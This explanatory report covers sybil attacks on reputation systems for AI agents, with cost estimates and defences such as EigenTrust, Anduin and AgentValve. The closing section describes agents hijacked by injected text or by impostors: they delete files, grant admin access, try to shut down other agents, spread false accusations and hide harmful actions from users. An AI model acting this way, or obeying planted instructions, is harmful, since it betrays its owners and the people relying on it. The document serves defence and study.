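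Damaging a competitor can cost even less. The contract accepts values as low as −10³⁸, so a single rating of −12,000 would pull the translation agent's average from 96 to just below 90, despite its 2,000 genuine ratings. If readers ignored values outside the range from 0 to 100, the attacker would need 134 ratings of zero, which would cost between $0.36 and $7.37. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, which a single extreme value can't distort. Pushing the translation agent's median below 90 would take just over 1,200 low ratings, but these would still cost only about $3 to $66. All these attacks work only if the reader includes the attacker's wallets in the list of reviewers.

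Sybil attackers have little to gain so far. Among the Base agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total. That is still 259 times the cost of a rating, and the gap will grow if agents start to receive larger payments while fees stay the same.

False reviews cost far more on Amazon. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, using research assistants in the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. The reviewer buys the product, usually waits about ten days, posts a five-star review, and gets a refund from the seller through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offers cash, averaging $6.24. Sellers accept only people in the United States who have an Amazon account and have reviewed products before.

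The seller's cost for each review, leaving out any cash, is

cost = M + P × (t + f + c)

where M is what the product costs to make, P is its price, t is the sales tax rate, f is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. Take a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. With average sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and a commission of 8%, the review costs about $19.40. Each genuine sale brings in $8 of profit, so the review pays for itself if it leads to two or three extra sales.

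Accounts without a history are much cheaper. Most platforms text new users a verification code, and an underground market sells access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) tracks the market's daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The vendors run banks of thousands of SIM cards. One card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so its cost per account is small.

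The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

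| What the attacker buys | Approximate cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| ERC-8004 ratings on Base | $2.70 |
| ERC-8004 ratings on Ethereum | $55 |
| Phone verifications in the UK | $100 |
| Phone verifications in the US | $260 |
| Phone verifications in Japan | $4,930 |
| Amazon reviews of a $25 product | $19,400 |

A fake Amazon review costs so much because the seller gives away a real product and needs a real person with an established account. Sellers still buy them. He and colleagues found that on an average day in 2020, about 23 Facebook groups were active, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, although some people and requests appeared in more than one group.

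### Fees and waiting periods

The simplest defence is to charge more for each rating. At $1 each, the 500 ratings that the law firm requires would cost a farm $500. But the translation agent's customers pay $4 for a document, and few would pay another dollar to post a rating that mainly helps other people. A larger share of the ratings would then come from those with something to gain, including the farm.

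A one-time fee for each reviewer's account is easier on regular customers. At $5 each, 500 accounts would cost a farm $2,500, or $25 per client if it used them for a hundred clients. An honest customer who needs a single translation would pay the full $5. Xiong and colleagues suggest making the cost rise with a reviewer's influence, either through a stake or by giving more weight to reviewers who have made larger payments.

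A minimum account age makes a farm wait rather than spend money. Once the farm has a stock of old accounts, its clients don't have to wait, while honest newcomers still have to wait the full period. If the law firm accepted only agents with at least a year on Ethereum's main ERC-8004 registry, it could not hire any before 29 January 2027, the registry's first anniversary.

Account age is more useful when combined with steady activity. A rule that ignores reviewers who do nothing but review would exclude the 80 wallets on Base. The farm would then have to keep its wallets active, which costs money on every network, though not much at Base's fees. On Amazon, sellers avoid this problem by recruiting people whose accounts already have a history.

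### Identity checks and proof of personhood

An identity check brings back the authority that Douceur's model leaves out. A marketplace could require reviewers to show a passport or register a company. A farm would then need stolen documents, shell companies or people willing to lend their names. Honest users would have to spend time on the check and trust someone with their documents, and those without suitable papers could not take part.

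The price of verifying a fake account by phone varies widely by country. A verification in Japan costs about 50 times as much as one in the UK, which would put off someone who wants 100,000 accounts but probably not someone who wants 50. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. A platform that accepts numbers from any country gains little from Japan's rules, because farms will buy numbers elsewhere. In 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

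Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to give each person one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. Ford and Strauss's pseudonym parties are one example. Other schemes scan a part of the body or rely on existing identity documents. If a scheme can reliably detect people who enrol twice, it prevents one person from posing as a thousand reviewers.

One person can run many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Running many agents is often legitimate, since a company may want separate ones for purchasing, translation and bookkeeping. A limit of one agent per person would inconvenience such a company and would do nothing about a dishonest operator's single agent. Limiting influence makes more sense. Xiong and colleagues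 recommend capping the effect that each person or organisation can have on a score, however many addresses it uses, so that the owner of a thousand agents would count as one reviewer.

A cap of this kind works only if the people behind the credentials are independent, but people can rent their credentials out. The Amazon reviewers are real, distinct people who would pass any test of personhood. If people lent a credential for about $6.24, the average cash payment on Amazon, 500 ratings would cost about $3,100. That is over a hundred times the cost on Ethereum today, but an operator might still pay it to win large contracts. A farm could also pay the same 500 people less per rating if it had steady work for them.

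Renting is particularly hard to detect when the users are agents. A person who rents out an Amazon account at least has to buy the product and write the review, whereas people who use agents normally approve a credential once and then let software act under it for months. Someone who has sold a farm access to their credential would do the same, and the marketplace would see the same valid signature. If a credential can never be replaced, its holder has some reason not to rent it out, because they would bear the consequences of any misuse. That reason is weaker for someone who has no other use for the credential.

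Companies are a further complication because they aren't people. When the law firm's purchasing agent rates a translator, the rating belongs to the firm. If an employee supplies the credential, the firm loses it when that employee leaves. If the firm gets its own credential, someone has to decide how many a group of related companies can have.

### Proof of payment

A marketplace can require every rating to refer to a payment from the reviewer to the rated agent, and check that the payment exists. This adds almost no burden for honest customers, because they have already paid. However, it makes their purchases easier to trace and excludes anyone who has only used a free trial.

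This rule protects well against sabotage. An attacker who wanted to post 134 ratings of zero for the translation agent would have to buy 134 translations at $4 each, giving $536 to the company it was trying to harm. Similarly, He and colleagues expect fake negative reviews of competitors to be rare on Amazon because the attacker would have to pay full price for each product.

It protects much less against self-promotion, because an operator that pays itself gets the money back and can reuse the same $4 for every rating. In the Amazon formula, the main cost is the product the seller gives away, but a fake translation costs nothing to produce. The sales tax, PayPal fee and commission may not apply either, which would leave only the network's fees.

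A commission changes this, because the farm loses part of each payment it makes to itself. If the marketplace kept 8% of each payment, as Amazon does for some products, every false rating of a $4 job would cost $0.32, and 500 would cost $160. Giving more weight to larger payments would make the farm pay more commission, but would also give rich customers more influence than poor ones. Another option is to count a payment only if the buyer has some connection to buyers already trusted by the person reading the ratings.

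### Detecting coordinated raters

The remaining approach is to let anyone post ratings and then look for groups of raters that act together. Xiong and colleagues traced funds and measured how many different agents each group rated, how often it returned to the same ones, and how much its scores and tags varied. This doesn't burden honest newcomers unless the detector mistakes them for part of a farm. That mistake is more likely with new customers than established ones, because an honest newcomer's recently funded wallet with a single rating looks the same as a farm's.

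Detection also has to be fast. Amazon deleted about half the reviews of the products that He and colleagues followed, but it took more than 100 days on average, and half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less. In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. He and colleagues compared these products with others whose purchased reviews Amazon happened to delete in a mass removal, and showed that the manipulation increased sales.

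The Amazon data suggest that fake reviews don't mostly help good new products get noticed. Some economists have argued that fake reviews may do little harm if they do. Strict detection would then hurt the newcomers that most need a first few ratings. But only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products began recruiting reviewers in their first month on sale. After the recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose considerably, especially for young products.

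Farm operators can adapt once they know what a detector looks for. They can easily vary scores, tags and timing, and use a language model to write a different comment for every rating. Hiding the source of the money takes more effort, but an operator can withdraw funds from an exchange directly to each new wallet. A detector will then flag thousands of innocent customers if it treats everyone funded by that exchange as one group, but miss the farm if it ignores exchanges. Only the exchange can tell whether a thousand withdrawals came from one customer or a thousand, because it keeps the accounts and has usually checked its customers' identities.

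## Trust graphs: from PGP's web of trust to ratings based on payments

A buyer that can't tell which raters are fake can still choose whose opinions to count. It can start with parties it already has reason to trust, add the parties they trust, and ignore everyone else. Sybils that praise one another then have no influence on the buyer unless someone in this circle has a link to them. Such links form a trust graph, which shows who vouches for, trades with or extends credit to whom. ERC-8004 requires readers to supply their own list of reviewers, and a trust graph is one way to draw up that list.

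### PGP's web of trust

The best-known early trust graph developed among users of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. To send Alice an encrypted email, Bob needs her public key, but an impostor could publish a key under her name. PGP has no central authority to confirm who owns a key, so its users sign each other's keys. If Carol has met Alice and checked her passport, Carol can sign Alice's key, and Bob can accept it if he trusts Carol to check carefully.

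Carol's signature certifies only that the key belongs to the person named on it. Alice may still be dishonest, or careless about whose keys she signs. Bob therefore keeps a private record of how much he trusts each person's signatures. By default, GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, accepts a key if it is signed by one fully trusted person or three partly trusted ones, and if the chain of signatures leading to it has no more than five steps.

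The web of trust stayed small because every signature required a meeting and an identity check, and the signer got little in return. The largest group in which chains of signatures led from every key to every other contained only tens of thousands of keys. The web was also open to flooding, because the public servers that distributed keys let anyone add a signature to anyone's key and never deleted one. In June 2019, attackers added many thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two PGP developers, which could make GnuPG freeze for anyone who downloaded those keys.

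The attack worked because the servers stored whatever they received. The junk signatures did not make any false key look genuine, since nobody trusted the signers. In response, GnuPG's developers made the software ignore other people's signatures on keys from these servers by default, which removed the web of trust from most people's everyday use.

Small communities still use PGP's web of trust. The Linux kernel project relies on one among its developers, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. In October 2024 the head of the Linux Foundation, citing the xz attack, called for a successor that would let developers prove they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. Such a system would make it harder to invent supporting accounts like those that helped Jia Tan. It would be less effective against a government that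 can send a real person to conferences for two years to form those relationships.

### Vouching for open-source contributors

A simpler kind of vouching reappeared in February 2026, when the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch. Willison (2026) describes it in a link blog entry, *7th February 2026*, as a response to the flood of worthless AI-generated code changes that open-source projects now receive. Newcomers can't contribute to a project that uses Vouch until an existing contributor vouches for them. Contributors can also block someone by denouncing them. The project lists the people vouched for and denounced in a plain text file.

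Unlike a PGP signature, a vouch is a judgement about whether someone is worth letting in, not about who they are. Within one project, Vouch is just a list of people to let in. It begins to resemble PGP when projects share their lists, which the documentation on Ecosyste.ms presents as a way to form a web of trust. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that a project could then check whether other projects already trust a newcomer.

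Sharing vouch lists also spreads mistakes. The agent Kai Gritun got changes into 22 projects within two weeks. If one of those projects had vouched for it and fifty others had imported that project's list, the agent would have gained access to all fifty without doing any work for them.

In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer presents an index that collects every public Vouch file on GitHub and computes one score per person. Vouches from projects with many stars, GitHub's version of a "like", count for more. rosslazer plans to let projects use this score to approve contributors automatically. But outsiders could inflate the public score, even though it draws on lists that maintainers compiled from their own experience. A farm can publish a Vouch file that names its own accounts and use other accounts to star the project.

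### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted members

The index weights each vouch by the popularity of the project that gave it. A more principled rule weights each opinion by the reputation of whoever holds it, but that reputation depends on other opinions. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) solved this circular problem for file-sharing networks, where malicious members were sending out fake files.

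Each member i counts its satisfactory downloads from member j, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total for all members, so that the shares it gives out add up to 1. This stops anyone from handing out unlimited trust. Calling these shares c_ij and collecting them in a table C, the scores t satisfy

t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p

The first term adds up the shares of trust each member has received, weighting each share by the giver's score. The second sends a fraction a of all trust back to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers, and divides it among them according to p. To find the scores, the system starts with all trust at the pre-trusted members and applies the formula repeatedly. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

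The pre-trusted members limit what a ring of sybils can collect. Suppose an attacker's identities give shares only to each other, and honest members pass a fraction L of all trust to them in each round. Trust then leaves the ring only through the second term, and the ring's total settles at

total = L × (1 − a) / a

If L is 1% and a is 0.1, the ring ends up with 9% of all trust, whether it has ten identities or ten thousand. If a were zero, trust could enter the ring but never leave, and the ring would eventually hold all of it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore call the pre-trusted members essential and warn that none of them must belong to a malicious group.

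An attacker can still raise its score by creating sybils. If it has one identity, which receives 1% of the trust honest members give and passes its own trust back to them, that identity's score is 0.9%. If the attacker adds one sybil and the two identities rate only each other, the first identity's score rises to about 4.7%, assuming honest members still pass it the same amount of trust.

In simulations with 63 honest members, three of them pre-trusted, EigenTrust kept fake files to around 10% of downloads when malicious members acted independently, even if they made up most of the network. Honest members sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust withstood three kinds of group attack but performed poorly against one in which two kinds of malicious member cooperated. Kamvar and colleagues modelled a partnership in which some members send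 only genuine files and use the trust they earn to raise the scores of others who send only fakes.

### Why the viewpoint matters

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful symmetric score can be sybil-proof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links or ratings, so that swapping the participants' names would not change it. A plain average over all reviewers and a count of customers are both symmetric.

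An attacker can copy the whole network by creating one sybil for every participant and giving the sybils the same links to each other as the originals have. The copy of the top-rated participant occupies the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule has to give both the same score. Copying can be cheap. At the median fee, reposting all 122,798 ratings that Xiong and colleagues found on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the agents and funding the wallets.

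A score computed from one participant's viewpoint can differ between the copy and the original, because that participant has links only to the original. This is necessary for sybil-proofness but not sufficient. EigenTrust favours the members named in p, but the attacker in the example above still gained from a sybil. Cheng and Friedman describe sybil-proof rules based on paths and flows from the viewer.

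With personal scores, the translation agent could no longer advertise an average of 96, because every buyer would see a different number. Misconduct would also hurt the agent's business less if the victim had few links to the agent's other customers, since the complaint might never reach them.

### The limits of passing trust on

A second problem arises when every identity with a good score can claim a benefit. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied networks whose members do work for one another without payment. Each member tracks how much others have contributed and consumed, and helps those with the best balance. Suppose Jan does ten hours of work for Ines, so she starts to believe his reports. He then creates a fake identity, Sam, and reports that Sam has done ten hours of work for him. Ines believes him and does some work for Sam, which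 benefits Jan. When Sam's credit runs out, Jan can repeat the process with another fake identity.

Seuken and Parkes concluded that every such system is open to some attack of this kind, with unlimited returns, if it meets four conditions: it ignores members with no links, treats members in identical positions alike, gives nobody a reason to misreport, and lets a single favourable report raise a stranger's score. The purpose of passing trust on is to let reports raise strangers' scores, so dropping the last condition would make the system much less useful. Requiring several independent reports protects against a small number of sybils, but leaves most honest strangers without a score.

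Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found that the proof left out the ten hours of real work Jan had to do before the attack. When that work is counted, this attack has only a limited return. They restored the impossibility result by adding the condition that creating another sybil doesn't lower the scores of the earlier ones. Many existing systems meet this condition.

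Some rules that satisfy Cheng and Friedman's condition remain open to this attack. Under such a rule, no sybil can score higher than its owner could have alone, but a hundred sybils might each score ten from the same ten hours of work. If each can use its score separately, the owner collects a thousand hours of work. A safe system must therefore also track how much trust the identities have used in total.

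### Defences based on friendship

Several defences try to identify sybils from the structure of a social network. An attacker can create any number of links among its own fake identities, but must gain an honest person's trust for each link to them. If it gains the trust of only a few honest people, only a few links connect the fake region of the network to the honest one.

SybilGuard, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2006, has both a member and a stranger trace long random paths from friend to friend, and accepts the stranger if the paths cross. Two honest members' paths usually cross, but a sybil's path tends to stay among other sybils. Their SybilLimit (2008) uses many shorter paths and admits far fewer sybils, roughly 10 to 30 for each link between honest members and sybils in a network of a million people. SybilRank (2012) spreads trust from known honest accounts for a small number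 of steps, adjusts for how many friends each account has, and ranks the accounts. The fakes should end up at the bottom, where staff can inspect them.

On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious turned out to be fake. Other tests gave less support to the assumptions behind these methods. Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that several of the methods in effect look for the community around a trusted account, so they can mistake an honest but loosely connected group for a group of fake accounts. Zhi Yang and colleagues found in 2011 that fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren had mostly befriended real users and seldom each other. The fake accounts didn't form a separate region that these methods could find, because many people accept friend requests from strangers.

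Friendships are also an awkward basis for a trust graph in a market. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that a service's users may have few real-world friends among its other users. Software agents, such as a law firm's purchasing agent and a translation agent, have no friends, but both have payment histories that a trust graph could use instead.

### Limiting the flow of trust

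A system can give every link a capacity, such as a sum of money, to limit how much trust passes along it, rather than classify identities. The maximum flow between two participants is the most trust that can pass from one to the other over all routes combined without exceeding any link's capacity. It equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate the two participants.

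Suppose honest agents have extended two links to an attacker's region, each with a capacity of 10. Every route into the region crosses at least one of them, so

total exposure ≤ 10 + 10 = 20

The limit remains 20 whether the attacker has four identities behind these links or ten thousand, even if the links among them have a capacity of 1,000 each. It rises only if an honest agent extends more trust. For the limit to apply to all the identities together, the system must also reserve capacity while a payment is using it. Otherwise each identity could receive 20, which is the weakness that Stannat and colleagues identified.

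Bazaar, which Post, Shah and Mislove proposed in 2011 for marketplaces such as eBay, links buyers and sellers by the value of their successful sales. Before a purchase, it checks whether the maximum flow through these links from buyer to seller covers the price. It sets that capacity aside during the sale and removes it permanently if the buyer reports fraud. A seller who built a record on cheap phone cases would therefore have trouble selling an expensive camera to a stranger.

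*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) limits the damage that each malicious user can do, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. A per-user limit is less helpful when one attacker can create a thousand accounts, whereas Bazaar's limit applies to the attacker's whole region.

### Anduin, a rating based on payments

Bazaar gives a yes or no answer about one sale, but a purchasing agent usually has to choose among hundreds of services. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapted maximum flow to rank them. Most of the team works at Circle, which issues USDC. They collected 66 million x402 payments, totaling $6.1 million, from 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

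Anduin needs no reviews, because it treats payments as evidence of trust. Suppose the law firm has paid $4 to a legal dictionary service. Two other customers of the dictionary have also used the translation agent. One paid $8 to each service and the other paid $1 to each. Trust can flow from the law firm to the dictionary, on to these two customers, and from them to the translation agent. Ramji and colleagues tested three ways to measure it:

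| Rule | What the two customers can pass on | Translation agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | They share the law firm's $4 | $4 |
| Summed flow | Each has its own $4, but the second has spent only $1 | $5 |
| Amplified flow | They share a pool of $4 for each customer, or $8 | $8 |

Plain flow often can't distinguish between candidates because many reach the same maximum, and it produced ties for 78% of buyers. The other two rules reward a service for having several customers in common with the buyer.

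An attacker can pay itself at almost no cost, but this gains it nothing unless its sybils also pay services the buyer already uses, and that money goes to someone else. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker that spends m dollars at those services can't score above m under any of the three rules, however many identities it creates.

The accuracy test used 90 days of payments, up to 21 June, to rank services, then compared the rankings with the new service each buyer paid next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new service that already had at least two customers. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate services each. The comparison rules were a count of each service's payments and collaborative filtering, which counts how many customers a service shares with the buyer.

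| Rule | Buyers whose next service ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

With a different weighting of payments, amplified flow reached 23.6%, making it about as accurate as collaborative filtering. Its advantage is that it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The cost is $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering. Usage counts look secure only at the very top, where an attacker would have to make 12.8 million payments to itself to overtake the busiest service.

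The 20% figure is for the hardest version of the attack. Reaching the top 25 for every buyer costs about 1.3% of their spending, which matters if a purchasing agent picks from a shortlist. Ranking first for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291. An attacker can also reuse its payments, because $100 spent at a popular service raises its score with all of that service's customers. It also gets something for its money, so if it needed the legal dictionary anyway, the manipulation would cost it little more than the fees.

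The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service. An attacker who builds a reputation by doing good work for a year will have many honest customers, and the trust that flows through them does not depend on m. Anduin makes a fake history more expensive but offers no special protection against someone who earns a real one and plans to exploit it.

### AgentValve, a limit on payments

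A high rank in Anduin doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) limits that loss by refusing payments that the trust graph can't support. Like Bazaar, it sets capacity aside for each payment, but it uses an Ethereum contract to do this instead of a marketplace company.

1. The buyer's software searches for one or more routes of trust to the provider with enough free capacity for the payment. It does this off the blockchain, where computing is cheap.
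2. The contract checks the routes, transfers the money, and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link along the way. If any link has too little, the payment fails.
3. The buyer reports how the job went. A good report releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider worth the amount paid. A neutral report only releases it. A bad report destroys it on every link of the route.
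4. If the buyer hasn't reported by the deadline, the contract treats the job as neutral.

The graph starts from a set of trusted agents called TrustRoots. A new provider can buy an initial link from one of them, at a non-refundable price equal to the link's capacity. An attacker who pays $100 for such links can therefore put at most $100 of honest agents' money at risk through them at any one time, and splitting the fee among many sybils doesn't raise this limit. An honest newcomer pays the fee to get started. The translation company would pay $4 to accept its first $4 job, and each satisfied customer would then add to its capacity.

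In tests with up to 10,000 sybils, losses under payment rules based on total positive feedback grew in proportion to the number of identities. With AgentValve, the amount at risk at any one time stayed at the capacity of the links into the attacker's region. The proof guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

Malicious buyers can abuse the same mechanism by sending payments along routes that pass through honest agents and then filing bad reports, which destroys trust between those agents. AgentValve limits the damage by capping route length. If routes can have at most six links, attackers who have paid honest agents $100 in total can destroy no more than $500 of capacity. Attackers can also tie up capacity by withholding their reports until the deadline, and repeat this with another payment.

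The limit also blocks honest payments, which is a bigger practical problem. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and it had only 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were impossible by any choice of routes because the links lacked the capacity. Even with generous limits on the length and number of routes, only half of the 100 went through. On a much denser artificial network with 8,192 agents, similar limits let every payment through. AgentValve would therefore work less well in a young market, where agents most need to deal with strangers, than in a mature one.

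Approving a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, depending on network fees. A direct link would often be enough, because 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data went to someone the sender had already paid. The approval would add 1 to 5% to the price of a $4 translation, but would at least quadruple the cost of the median x402 payment. Using a single route with eight links costs two to three times as much as using a direct link, and reporting on the job costs extra.

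The guarantee limits how much honest agents could lose at any one moment, but not their total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and the provider can use it again. A client who can't read the original of a translated contract may not discover a missing liability clause for years, and by then the translator may have cheated hundreds of others. The limit also counts only the payment, so the law firm would risk $4 of capacity while sending the translator a confidential contract worth far more.

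### Newcomers, popularity and trusted members

All these systems need existing links, so they offer newcomers little. Anduin can't rank anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and can't rate a service until a customer with a link to the buyer has used it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved services, which brings back a central authority for the first purchase. Links can also be misleading when several agents share one wallet, because the payment record then mixes, for example, a bookkeeping agent's purchases with a translation agent's.

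A high score in a trust graph can easily reflect popularity rather than quality. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest members in which everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring member available. One member ended up supplying most of the files, and it was a different one in each run. Early luck had brought it more downloads, which raised its score and brought it still more. The researchers fixed this by choosing members at random in proportion to their scores and reserving a 10% chance for those with a score of zero, which also let newcomers be chosen.

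Anduin's accuracy test has a similar weakness, because it checks which service a buyer paid next, not whether the buyer was satisfied. The buyer paid only once in 51% of buyer-service pairs. Some of these buyers may have needed the service only once, while others may have left because it was bad, but the graph counts both as endorsements. Repeat business is better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues weighted the graph by the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a service, the service the buyer paid next ranked first for 25.5% of buyers, the best result of any weighting they tried. An attacker can fake repeat business too, but each extra day of history takes a day to produce.

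Finally, the guarantees assume that certain parties are honest: the pre-trusted members in EigenTrust, the TrustRoots in AgentValve, and every service the buyer already uses in Anduin. If an attacker takes over the legal dictionary, the attacker's sybils can pay the dictionary any amount, because the attacker gets the money back. Under plain flow, the attacker's translation service still can't score more than the $4 that the law firm once spent. Under the two more accurate rules, each sybil counts as another customer with its own $4, so a thousand sybils would produce a score of $4,000 for about $34 in network fees.

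## Hijacked agents: what happens to a record when control changes unseen

An attacker who takes over an established agent gets a genuine record without building or faking one. The translation agent's 2,000 ratings took ten months of work, and whoever gains control of the agent can use them the next day. Defences against fake identities don't help, because the customers, payments and ratings are all real.

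An outsider can take control of an agent by stealing its credentials, planting text that redirects the agent when read, or convincing the agent that they are its owner. The checks a buyer can make give different results in each case.

### Which checks still pass

A thief with a copy of the translation agent's key can sign messages that any buyer will verify as the agent's. An auditor's signed statement that the company runs the agent also remains valid. An attestation would expose a thief who runs different software on another machine, but not one who has broken into the company's server and gives orders to the real agent. If the agent's ERC-8004 payments go to a separate wallet, the thief has to change the registered address to collect them. That change is visible on the public ledger, so a purchasing agent could refuse to pay an address that changed recently.

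Hijacking an agent through the content it reads leaves fewer clues. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives an example of what it calls a hijacked authorized agent. A scientist asks an agent to find out why a job failed on a shared supercomputer. The error log contains a planted instruction, which leads the agent to open files from another project that the scientist also belongs to. The computer's records show only permitted activity by the scientist. Logins identify the user and permissions determine which files the user may open, but neither records what task the agent was given.

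The valid credential then misleads the buyer. It correctly identifies the agent, and the buyer uses the agent's record to predict its behavior, but that record comes from jobs in which nobody had redirected the agent. If hidden text in a contract hijacks the translation agent, the law firm will still see the usual name, a valid signature, approved software and perhaps a fluent translation.

The effect of a hijack can outlast a single job. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat access. One researcher, who did not own the agent, persuaded it to keep a link in its memory to a shared "constitution" that the researcher could edit. After later edits, the agent tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also sent the link to another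 agent without being asked. A hash of the memory file would not have revealed the edits, because the link stayed the same while the document changed.

In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as an agent's owner by changing their display name to match the owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent compared the account's permanent ID number and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access. In a later test, an impostor had the agent email its contacts a made-up accusation against a named person. Because the message came from the agent's real account, the impostor was using the agent's reputation to damage that person's.

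| | Stolen credential | Hijacking by content | Posing as the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Auditor's statement naming the operator | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Attestation of the software | Fails if the thief runs other software | Passes | Passes unless the impostor changes the software |
| Attested hash of the instructions | Fails if the thief uses other instructions | Passes | Fails if the impostor edits them |
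| What the buyer sees | Usual name and record, perhaps a new wallet | Usual name, record and software | Usual name and record, perhaps new instructions |

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents there post, comment and vote, and earn a reputation score called karma. The founder said that AI had written all of the site's code. Within days, the cloud security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could take over any account.

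Registration on Moltbook was already weak. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site did not limit how many agents one person could register and could not check whether an "agent" was software. Its roughly 17,000 agent owners had an average of 88 agents each.

The larger problem was that Moltbook had not restricted access to its database. Many websites send each visitor's browser a database key, which is safe if access rules limit what the key can do. Without those rules, Moltbook's key gave access to the whole database. Wiz could read every agent's login key, as well as about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of those conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services, so the leak also exposed accounts at another company.

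An outsider with an agent's login key could post and send messages as that agent. One exposed entry belonged to an agent with 502,223 karma and only 18 followers. Kirk (2026) points out in *Agents run amok* that a thief could have used a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud.

Outsiders could also change what other agents had written. Wiz confirmed this by editing a live post, and warned that an attacker could have inserted instructions that thousands of agents would read. The same flaw therefore allowed both credential theft and hijacking agents through posts. Injection attacks were common on Moltbook anyway. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that counted 506 in the first 72 hours, most of them from one actor. Some could make an agent upvote posts or follow accounts, so that agents with honest owners would give false ratings.

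Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's team secured the agents' keys by 23:29 and the private messages by 00:13. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts, and after the team fixed that, Wiz found more exposed tables. The team finished the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Moltbook also reset every agent's login key, since closing the database would not have stopped anyone who had already copied the keys.

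Fixing the exposure could not reveal which posts and votes were genuine. Wiz says the exposure raises questions about all posts, votes and karma scores from that period. Tran adds that an account might have been a real agent, a hijacked one, a person's script or a person, and that readers had few reliable ways to tell which.

### How often hijacking by content succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running 13 models, most of them from late 2025. Participants controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5%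 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hidden attacks are especially harmful to a reputation system. In one scenario, a hijacked agent checking for urgent emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user sees a tidy summary and would probably rate the agent well, so the hijacking could raise the agent's score.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants saw the earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger. However, the rates also include many failures by beginners. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and an agent that handles valuable contracts is more likely to attract people like them.

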